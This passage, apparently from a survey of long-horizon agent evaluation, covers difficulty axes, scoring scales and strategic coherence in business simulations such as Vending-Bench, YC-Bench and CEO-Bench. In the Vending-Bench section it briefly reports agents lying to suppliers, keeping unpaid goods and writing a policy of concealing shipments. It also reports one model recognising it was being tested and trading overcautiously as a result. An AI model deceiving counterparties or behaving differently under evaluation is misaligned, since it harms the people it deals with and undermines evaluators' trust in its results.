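Every model did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, but two of them did better on the largest than on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also describe the rankings as unstable, and suggest that small differences in adaptation are more likely to decide longer games. Chance could produce much of this instability. The leader on the 6-by-6 grid won only one more game than each of the next two models, and the leader on the 8-by-8 grid won only one more than the runner-up. With 50 games each, the standard error of the difference between two models' win rates is nearly 10 percentage points.

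Grid size was the only setting that varied. But the agent's fixed window of 25 cells can cover 69% of the smallest grid and only a quarter of the largest, so on larger grids the agent has more hidden information to deal with as well as further to walk. The rules for movement and energy changed every 25 steps, and the agent was moved to another tile every 50. GPT-5.2's successful games averaged 35 steps on the smallest grid and 85 on the largest, so a typical short game included one rule change, while a typical long game included three rule changes and one forced move.

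As games get longer, designers can keep disruptions 25 steps apart, which adds more of them, or keep their number constant, which makes them rarer. Either choice is reasonable. A designer interested in distance could use one disruption per game, while one interested in long deployments would probably prefer regular intervals. With regular intervals, the whole fall in performance shouldn't be attributed to distance, because longer games also contain more disruptions.

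Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied noise, hidden cells, spreading hazards and forced moves one at a time, with the other disturbances turned off. Some models apparently did better with moderate noise or frequent forced moves. With five games per setting, one extra win raises the score by 20 points, so these improvements may well be luck. Testing disturbances one at a time also can't detect interactions between them. For example, an agent might cope with noise alone but fail when noise is combined with forced moves.

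Step limits raise the same problem. AgentCE-Bench stops every run after 600 steps, which allows 600 steps per gap in the shortest tasks and about 29 in the longest. MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 454 steps, and a sixth of its tasks had only one gap. If those one-gap tasks took 100 steps each, the rest averaged about 524, and many would have reached the limit. Its failures on long tasks may therefore reflect the limit as well as its planning. A limit of, say, 60 steps per gap would treat short and long tasks more evenly, although longer runs would still build up more history.

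The amount of reasoning a model may do is another budget. Shadarevian and colleagues had four model families play the same deals of their generated betting games with low and high reasoning effort. Every family won more with high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant. A designer can hold effort constant across difficulty levels or vary it as another factor.

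### Measuring the axes after building the games

Shadarevian and colleagues did not build a factorial design. Their generator draws the rules of two-player card games at random, and simulated play then measures each game on five axes:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can meet.
- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between actions changes with later play and unseen cards.
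- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison changes with the opponent.
- Information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account.
- Precision is the cost of a small departure from the best action.

These measurements don't use a language model, so they avoid the circularity in Wang and Li's household study, where some of the supposed measures of difficulty described the agents' behavior.

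The generator accepted 2,000 games out of 12,351 attempts. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 games that differed as widely as possible on an earlier set of measures, and 12 models played more than 40,000 matches of them. Nine models played in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September and faced fewer opponents, so their scores are less certain.

The gap between the six strongest models and the three weakest grew most with temporal contingency, the degree to which the best action depends on what comes next. The gap was 1.89 chips a game wider in the top third of games on that axis than in the bottom third. For state space, the increase was 1.73 chips a game. The gap shrank as opponent dependence rose.

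These comparisons overlap because games with more temporal contingency also tended to have larger state spaces (correlation 0.44). The strongest correlation between any two axes was 0.50 in absolute value. In a factorial design, these correlations would be zero. Shadarevian and colleagues instead fitted all five axes together to estimate each one's effect with the others held constant. Of the 60 resulting effects, one per model per axis, 11 were statistically significant, including six for temporal contingency.

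Statistical adjustment works only for differences that somebody has measured. Rulebook length, for example, ranged from about 8,600 to nearly 39,000 characters, and the longer rulebooks belonged mostly to games with large state spaces. When Shadarevian and colleagues adjusted for length, the effects of temporal contingency hardly changed, but Llama-3.3-70B's apparent disadvantage from a larger state space shrank from 0.51 chips to 0.20. Much of the model's difficulty with complicated games may therefore have come from the length of the instructions.

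Temporal contingency isn't a pure measure of planning either, as Shadarevian and colleagues point out. Suppose a player calls heads or tails on a hidden coin, winning a chip if right and losing one if wrong. The game has only one move, so there is nothing to plan, but it gets the highest possible score for temporal contingency because the better call depends entirely on the hidden coin. The wider gap between models could therefore come from differences in looking ahead, in handling uncertainty about the cards, or in both.

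### Interaction depends on the scale

A complete factorial design still leaves a decision about how to compare the results. Take an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9 when few options are plausible and 0.8 when many are. If one mistake is enough to fail, the compounding formula gives these success rates for tasks of 4 and 12 steps:

| Accuracy per step | 4 steps | 12 steps | Loss in percentage points | Share of successes kept |
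|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 28.2% | 37.4 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 41.0% | 6.9% | 34.1 | 17% |

In percentage points, lengthening the task lowers the success rate by about the same amount in both rows, so length and the number of plausible options appear not to interact. If anything, the drop is slightly smaller when there are many options. As a ratio, though, the drop is much larger with many options, where the agent keeps only 17% of its successes, compared with 43% when there are few.

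A third scale removes the interaction. Tripling the number of steps cubes the success rate in both rows, since 0.656³ is 0.282 and 0.410³ is 0.069. All three scales describe the same agent, whose steps are equally hard at both lengths, so the apparent interaction comes from the arithmetic.

The right scale depends on the question. A shop owner who wants to know how many more jobs will fail needs percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether long tasks make the individual steps harder should compare the result with the formula's prediction. Some interactions appear on any scale. In *TimeART*, adding tools raised the trained model's score and lowered the untrained model's, and stretching the scale can't reverse the direction of either change.

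This problem arises in practice with the betting games, which have no single natural unit. Measured in chips, the gap between the best and worst models on the eight games that Shadarevian and colleagues rated hardest was 1.69 times the gap over all 50 games. But hard games may simply have higher stakes. Dividing each game's results by the spread of its payoffs under random play reduced the ratio to 1.35. Dividing by the spread of the models' own results reduced it to 1.12, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.25. This last unit is deliberately conservative, because the spread it divides by includes the differences between models. All three ratios are above one, so the gap does seem to widen on the hardest games, but how much it widens depends heavily on the unit.

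Yang and colleagues report another possible interaction. They made tool calls fail at random for one Qwen model, at rates of 10% and 30%, and found that tasks with many gaps and decoys were particularly sensitive to these failures. They ran this test only on course schedules, where each combination has one task, so each cell of the grid is a single success or failure. Longer tasks also contain more calls that can fail, so one would expect extra losses on them even if the agent handled each failed call equally well at every length.

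### Floors and ceilings

Scores near 0% or 100% leave little room for an axis to show an effect. By the same formula, an agent with 0.5 accuracy per step falls from 6.3% at 4 steps to 0.02% at 12, a loss of about 6 points. At 0.99 it falls from 96.1% to 88.6%, a loss of about 7 points, compared with 37 points at 0.9. The weakest and strongest agents seem almost equally unaffected by length, although at 12 steps the weakest almost never succeeds and the strongest still completes most of its tasks.

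Qwen3.5-0.8B solved two of AgentCE-Bench's 324 tasks, so its flat results contain no information about gaps or decoys. Qwen3-235B's zeros on the two larger grids don't prove that it could never succeed there, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would lose all 50 games about 8% of the time.

*CogniLoad* (2025) is a set of reasoning puzzles whose length, inherent difficulty and proportion of irrelevant statements can each vary separately. With 100 statements, the strongest models scored between about 93% and 97% whatever the proportion of irrelevant ones. Small models' scores were low and also almost unaffected. Mid-range models did worst when the proportion of irrelevant statements was intermediate. Only the mid-range models' scores had room to move in both directions, so these results don't establish that irrelevant statements affect only those models.

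The highest achievable success rate is sometimes below 100%. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's default grid, the agent needs three key fragments but the map starts with two. Each of the grid's two special tiles yields a fragment with probability 0.5 if the agent has enough energy. If those tiles were the only other source, even a perfect player would find a third fragment only 75% of the time. Hidden cells can also contain fragments, so the real maximum is probably higher and may change with the size of the grid.

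The newest models play the easier betting games almost perfectly. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated perfect play for 27 of the 50 games and scored individual decisions on 24 of them. Frontier models chose a best action 98% of the time in the easiest third of games and 93% in the hardest, while the weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra stayed at 98.6% or above in every third. Difficulty may still affect it, because the researchers could score only two of the 16 hardest games. The rest were too large to solve, so on those GPT-6 Astra can be compared only with other models.

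## Strategic coherence: what it is and how it is scored

In the smaller betting games, researchers could calculate the best action and check each decision against it. Nobody can do that for a year of running a business, so business simulations usually score the money an agent has left at the end. Their designers often treat that score as a measure of strategic coherence, which means how well an agent's actions over time fit one goal and one plan that the agent revises only when it has a reason to.

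Chen and colleagues define coherence similarly in their survey, *The Horizon Gap*. A coherent agent acts consistently with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without silently drifting, forgetting earlier commitments or contradicting itself. Both definitions let the plan change, which makes coherence harder to score than persistence.

### Three agents in the same shop

Suppose three agents each run a copy of the shop for 30 days. One of them, the discounter, plans to sell lemonade below cost for two weeks to win regular customers, and then raise the price. It sets cash aside for the losses and raises the price on day 15, as planned. The customers leave, and the month ends in a loss. The plan was bad, but the agent's actions fitted it, and before day 15 the agent had no evidence that the customers would leave. If it then kept the high price for two more weeks while the lemonade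 sat unsold, it would be stubborn, because it would be ignoring a reason to revise the plan.

The bargain hunter buys batteries on Monday because a supplier has cut the price, sells umbrellas on Tuesday because it is raining, and carries on like this all month. Every move makes a profit, and it finishes with more money than the other two. All its moves serve one goal, but no plan connects them, so it succeeds without much strategic coherence. The lack of a plan would not hurt it in a shop whose till resets every night. Coherence matters when decisions are coupled, for example when buying batteries on Monday uses up the cash needed for Tuesday's umbrellas.

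The switcher starts with the cheapest supplier. On day 10 it learns that customers have returned a fifth of the goods, so it moves to a better supplier and raises its prices to cover the cost. A measure that counted changes of plan would rank it below the discounter, but it is coherent because the returns gave it a reason to change. If it had made the same changes without any returns, it would have been drifting.

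The same purchases can therefore be coherent or incoherent, depending on what the agent knew and intended. The bargain hunter also poses a problem for the definition, because "take the best deal each day" could count as a plan. Anyone who sees only the purchases can invent a plan that fits them. A fair test needs a record of the plan made before the agent acts, such as the agent's own notes.

An agent needs memory or notes to stay coherent over a long run, but it can remember a plan perfectly and still not follow it. Coherence is also different from consistency across repeated runs, because an agent that opened a discount shop in one run and a luxury shop in the next could follow its plan both times.

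### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and moves stock from storage to the machine. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, which excludes the value of unsold stock.

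The newest ranking dates from mid-November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the balances of Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supplies the others in this selection:

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
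| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (ranked 12th) | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

All of these models ended with at least eighteen times their starting money. Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra's average, which is larger than the gap between its average and Gemini 4 Carbon's, so a few more runs could reverse their order.

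A low balance doesn't necessarily come from incoherence. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognised it was being tested and recalled details from the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. Such caution could be part of a coherent plan if the agent believes that anyone it deals with may be trying to trick it. Andon Labs attributes the low score only partly to this caution, and the agent also had trouble with its memory.

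This kind of suspicion would be less reasonable if the customers were real. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up and run real businesses, and the score is real profit. In early December, eight of the listed businesses had each made zero to four sales and lost between $18 and $503. That is too few sales to tell whether a business has a bad strategy or is just new.

A high balance can hide an agent's broken promises. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of concealing duplicate shipments. An agent that writes down a dishonest policy and follows it acts coherently, so coherence does not guarantee good conduct.

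Andon Labs also observes that the top models use tools at a steady rate throughout the year. Steady tool use is closer to a measure of coherence than the balance is, but an agent could also keep a steady rate by repeating the same few commands all year.

### Writing a rule and breaking it

In Vending-Bench, a wrong price reduces sales the next day. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed *YC-Bench* to delay the consequences of bad decisions. The agent runs a startup for a year with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. About a third of the clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts a job from one, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. These clients pay well, and the agent can identify them only from its failures. Repeated work for an honest client builds trust, which can halve the work in later jobs. Each finished job raises the salaries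 of the employees who did it.

The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, a file of notes that stays in view for the whole run. Any lesson from March that should affect a decision in August has to be in the scratchpad.

The study covered 12 models with three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 averaged more than $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven finished below their starting capital. The differences appeared after about 60 days. The successful agents had concentrated on one or two clients, so each job made the next one easier. They also wrote down which clients to avoid and accepted adversarial jobs a quarter as often as the next best model. Half of the models accepted such jobs more often than chance.

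He and colleagues call use of the scratchpad the strongest predictor of success. The results for five models show that the number of notes is not enough:

| Model | Notes per 100 turns | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | $1,270,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | $1,210,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | $394,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 |
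| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 |

Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but didn't act on them. On turn 7 of one run, it noted a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Over the whole run, it had about seven jobs open at once, with a peak of 16. The rules were still in its context, so forgetting doesn't explain the failure.

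The agents' standing instructions recommended running several jobs at once when possible, which contradicted Sonnet's rule. Sonnet may have broken its rule to follow those instructions, but that doesn't excuse skipping the feasibility check.

Grok correctly wrote in its notes that it had enough money left for a month, and it named a client to avoid. When it had enough money left for six days, it accepted a job from another client, for whom it had never successfully completed a job. Even Opus, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, once accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist.

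Gemini 3 Flash hardly wrote anything. It repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a job, assign all eight employees, start work, advance the clock. It failed all 12 adversarial jobs it took in a run, but completed enough other work to stay solvent. Its average final funds were almost four times Sonnet's, so ranking the two by funds would put an agent with no developed strategy above one that wrote sensible rules and ignored them. That ranking correctly measures business success, but not how well either agent followed a plan.

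He and colleagues also let four models see 20, 30, 40 or 50 recent turns. Three did best with 30 and GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and all four got worse beyond their best setting. Each setting had three runs, so chance could explain some of this, but the results don't support the idea that seeing more past turns steadily improves performance.

### Following up on earlier decisions

RetailBench, the simulated supermarket, has no single score for the stability of a strategy. Zhang and colleagues instead measure whether agents return to their earlier decisions. The follow-up rate is the share of products an agent acted on that received another action within seven days. A second measure gives the share of stockouts, returns and expired goods that the agent never attended to afterwards. Two of the agents and the hand-written policy had these results:

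| Decision-maker | Follow-up rate | Events left unattended | Final net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written policy | 99.4% | 0.40% | 131,510 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.2% | 0.28% | 10,121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | 0.42% | 24,351 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed up far more often than GPT-5.5 but ended with less than half as much money. It also left fewer events unattended than the hand-written policy, which earned thirteen times as much. Following up is therefore not enough for success, and it is not quite the same as coherence. A product that sells steadily may need no new action for a week, and an agent that raises a price on Monday and reverses it on Tuesday for no reason still gets credit for following up.

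The agents also acted on only one to eight products a day, compared with 38 for the hand-written policy, and missed between 33% and 88% of the cases where a product was selling especially well or had run out. Zhang and colleagues count this narrow attention, along with poor follow-up, as a lack of a consistent long-term policy.

Agents also failed in two other ways. Some ordered goods or changed prices on incomplete evidence. GPT-5.5 looked up everything it needed before 97% of its orders and price changes, while Grok-4.3 never did. Other failures came from relying on surface information. Across all the agents, 55.6% of supplier choices were for the cheapest supplier and 21.5% were for the one with the best quality. Agents could infer quality only from returns and reviews.

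Always buying from the cheapest supplier may be unwise, but it is a consistent policy. Only the failures of attention and follow-up bear directly on coherence. Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic, because it doesn't isolate how much each failure contributed to the losses.

### Five hundred days as chief executive

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), first released in June 2026, an agent has to coordinate more decisions than in the other simulations. It runs a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the simulation lasts 500 days. The agent has a database of 19 tables and 34 tools for managing areas such as prices, advertising, product development, server capacity and contracts with large customers. It writes programs that call the tools and can take unlimited turns in each simulated week.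 The score is the final cash balance, and the run ends in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero.

The simulation has 26 customer groups, and the agent can't see their satisfaction or willingness to pay. Decisions affect one another strongly. Poor service to one group can damage the company's reputation with related groups, and a successful advertising campaign can overload the servers. The agent often pays costs immediately but receives the resulting revenue weeks later. Explicit rules determine almost every outcome. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu preferred this to having a language model play the suppliers, as in Vending-Bench, because a model in that role may reward an agent's unrealistic promises.

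Their harness clears the agent's history at the start of each week and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Any plan that lasts longer than a week has to survive in that file or in other files the agent saves. They ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. These are eight of them:

| Model | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
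|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,000 | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,314,000 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,000 | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 | 414 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

Only the top three models finished any run above their starting cash, and all three went bankrupt at least once. Ranking by the best run favours models that take risks. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second although two of its runs ended around day 190, while Qwen 3.7 Max survived every run but never made a profit.

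A simple program with no language model finished with $15.76 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted server capacity to recent use. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu searched for the program's best settings in the simulator itself, an advantage the agents didn't have. Even so, its mostly fixed plan beat every agent in a market designed to reward adaptation. The researchers put the highest possible balance at roughly $2.2 billion, which they call a loose estimate.

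The successful agents used different strategies. Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers to the end and was still adjusting its plan late in the run. Opus 4.8 built up many customers early but had none left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Losing every customer can be a sensible way to maximise cash on day 500, even though it looks like a collapse, because scoring ends that day and the company has little reason to invest in its future. Opus 4.7 decided early to spend less, wait and protect its cash. It held to this plan more firmly than the two stronger Claude models held to any of theirs, but its best run ended with 7% of its starting money.

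Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also compared the behaviour of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with that of three weak models. The two strong models spent more of their advertising money on the best channel for each customer group, forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately, and used the word "if" more often in their notes. The forecasts are useful because each agent had to commit to a number before it knew the result. But they measure understanding of the business, and an agent can correctly predict its own decline without doing anything about it. Counting "if" is a very rough measure of planning, since an agent can write down a contingency and then ignore it.

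### Changing the competitor, the harness and the length

In CEO-Bench, a competitor raises customers' expectations on a fixed schedule and in response to the agent's improvements. In the standard version, a 10-point improvement in product quality raises expectations by 2 to 5 points. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this rise set to 1, 2 or 3 points, with the fixed schedule alone, and with no competitor. Weaker competition generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor made it much easier. A good part of the standard version's difficulty therefore comes from the changing market rather than the number of days.

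The harness also affected how well a model did and how attentive it appeared. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, than in the minimal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex. Both took far fewer turns per simulated day in the programming harnesses. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused the change, but they couldn't inspect either harness fully.

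For the length experiment, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu cut the run to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. No evaluated model finished with more than its starting $1 million. Agents can therefore lose money in this simulation even without hundreds of days in which to lose track of their strategy. They conclude that most current models coordinate decisions poorly, even towards a short-term goal.

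That conclusion may be right, but a shorter run also leaves less time for investments to pay back. Suppose an advertisement costs $100 and brings in a customer who pays $30 every 30 days, starting 30 days later. In a 50-day run, the company receives one payment and loses $70. In a 500-day run, it can receive 16 payments, or $480, for a profit of $380. The company also begins with no customers, so a 50-day run consists mostly of the expensive early phase, and a balance just below $1 million might be close to the best possible.

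However, the agents knew that they had only 50 days. Buying that advertisement would have been a mistake for them, and an agent that saw this could have limited its spending. Small losses might be unavoidable running costs, but large ones would suggest poor planning even over a short period. To judge the losses, we need to know the best balance achievable in 50 days, or at least what a rule-based program tuned for 50 days would earn.

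The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length either. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through the full simulation but finished its best run with $33,000, a collapse that a 50-day test would miss. Its strategy may have become less coherent over time, or the market may have become harder as competitors improved. To find out which, a designer could save the state of a healthy company on day 200 and give it to a fresh agent for the next 50 days. The fresh agent would face the same market as agents that had run the company from the start, and its investments would have the same time to pay back. If it did much better than they did, something about the long run would explain the gap.

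### How much agents vary between runs

GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, so much of the difference probably began with the model's own choices. Some researchers treat such variation as a form of incoherence.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) takes its name from a theory that Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. To test this on AI models, the paper divides a model's error into two parts:

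Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. In a hypothetical example, the best order for a shop is 100 units, and agents make the same decision in four separate runs:

| Orders in four runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
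| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 60, 80, 120, 140 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 70, 90, 70, 90 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 90, 100, 90, 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

If the best order is 100 units, an agent that always orders 80 makes a consistent error, while one whose orders scatter evenly around 100 makes variable errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares consistent failures to the pursuit of a wrong objective and variable failures to industrial accidents.

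The study found that as models become more capable and make fewer errors overall, error-incoherence falls on easy tasks but tends to rise on hard ones. Better models are not necessarily more erratic on hard tasks, because error-incoherence also rises when bias shrinks more than variance. In the table, the agent that orders 90 or 100 units has a quarter of the variance of the one that orders 70 or 90, but its error-incoherence is higher for this reason.

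Error-incoherence also differs from strategic coherence because it compares separate runs rather than decisions within one run. An agent that broke its own rules the same way in every run would have an error-incoherence of zero, while one that chose at random between two good plans and followed each through could have a high value. Calculating error-incoherence also requires a correct answer, and running a business for a year rarely has one. Final balances are a poor substitute because a small early difference can lead to bankruptcy in one run and a fortune in another.

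### Measuring coherence directly

Chen and colleagues found in their survey that a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by scoring the steps along the way. The most direct way to score coherence is to compare an agent's stated plans with its later actions. YC-Bench's notes already contain rules that a program could check, such as never accepting work from a certain client. If that client offers 40 more jobs and the agent accepts two, the agent has broken the rule in 5% of the cases where it could have.

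An agent that writes no rules can't break any, so the score must include the number of checkable rules as well as how often the agent broke them. The plans should also come from the agent's private notes, because what it tells others may differ from what it plans to do. GPT-6 Sol, for example, sold goods it had promised a supplier it would withdraw, but it may have been following its real plan.

Contradictory decisions are another sign of incoherence. An agent might change suppliers in the morning and change back in the afternoon, paying a fee each time, without having learned anything new. Some reversals are deliberate, though. A shop that raises a price for two days and then lowers it may be testing how customers react. A scorer would have to check whether the agent had planned the test and whether it used the result.

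Testing the response to new evidence requires an experiment. A designer could save a run at one point and continue it in many copies. Some copies would receive news that undermines the plan, such as a supplier doubling its prices, and others would receive news of similar length that has no bearing on it. The rates at which three hypothetical agents change their plans might look like this:

| Agent | After relevant news | After irrelevant news | Difference |
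|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Drifting | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Responsive | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

The difference between the two rates separates the responsive agent from the other two, whereas counting only changes of plan would make the stubborn agent look the most coherent. The designer would also have to check that the changes make sense, since an agent could respond to a supplier doubling its prices by ordering more from it.

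YC-Bench contains a natural version of this test. The amount of work jumps as soon as the agent accepts an adversarial job, so a scorer could count how many more jobs the agent accepts from that client afterwards. The count would depend on whether the agent notices the jump as well as whether it acts on it. Opus 4.6 usually flagged the bad clients by about turn 25, while Sonnet 4.6 went back to some of them without ever recording the pattern.

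Step-by-step measures can lose their value if developers also use them for training. Chen and colleagues warn that evaluation and training may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A model rewarded for writing contingency plans would probably write more of them, which would raise its count of "if" whether or not it acted on any.

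## From a failed level to a claim about planning

Few benchmarks score coherence directly, so most claims that an agent plans badly rest on a drop in its score from one difficulty level to a higher one. Suppose an agent makes a profit in the five-day shop and goes bankrupt in the fifty-day version. The usual reasoning from that result to a weakness in planning has five premises:

1. The agent passes the low level and fails the high one.
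2. The two levels differ only in how much planning they demand.
3. The agent failed because it planned badly.
4. The harness and the budget of time, steps or text did not decide the result.
5. The result carries over to other tasks.

The conclusion that the agent is weak at long-horizon planning depends on all five. A 2025 dispute over an old puzzle shows how easily they can fail.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

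In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the last peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write out every move without tools, and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which varied by model. On the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning,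 although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that these models lack general problem-solving ability for planning tasks.

Another of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and their managers cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's manager unless their own manager is there too. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had counted the models' attempts at these unsolvable puzzles as failures.

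Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from a revised version and replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply because it shows that the models also failed on solvable puzzles. Running a solver on every task before the test would have prevented the mistake.

### Room to write the answer

Lawsen also argued that the models had stopped writing out moves rather than failed to reason. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the moves for 12 disks but not 13. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials.

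The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, since the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Ending the list early would not cause a wrong move there.

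Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the previous answer had reached. The model made ten attempts at each size and still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often repeated cycles of legal moves without getting closer to a solution.

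Splitting the answer up removes the need for one long text, but the model can still make mistakes. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, whether it used one answer or fifty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures to the puzzle's structural complexity, but a small, constant error rate could also have produced them.

The two sides also disagreed about the program. Shojaee and colleagues object that the standard solution is probably in the models' training data, and compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out many steps itself. But a program is a macro-action that reduces the required horizon to one action, and most agents in use can write and run one. A model's failure to write out 255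 moves without a program is therefore weak evidence about what an agent with a command line can do.

An agent can fail a test because of its harness, just as a model can fail a puzzle because of an output limit. In CEO-Bench, for instance, two strong models scored lower when a programming harness replaced the minimal one. To support a claim about the model, a designer can repeat the test with a larger budget and at least one other harness, and check that the failure remains.

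### A million moves, one at a time

A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. On every other move, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. In between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. A player who knows this rule never has to look ahead, so adding disks makes a level longer without requiring more planning.

Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap ends of a line by sliding and jumping. The models did no better on either puzzle and collapsed at about the same size. The researchers found this surprising, because following a method should take less work than finding one. The result also weakens the case for a planning failure, because if giving a model the plan doesn't help, the lack of a plan was probably not what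 held it back.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. In each call, the model received the rule, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. It repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

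If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right move wins by k votes with probability:

P(right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model is right on 99.9% of moves. Without voting, its chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a lead of two votes raises this to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. This works only if the votes are fairly independent. In a check on 10,000 sampled moves, two separate runs of the model never both made a mistake on the same move.

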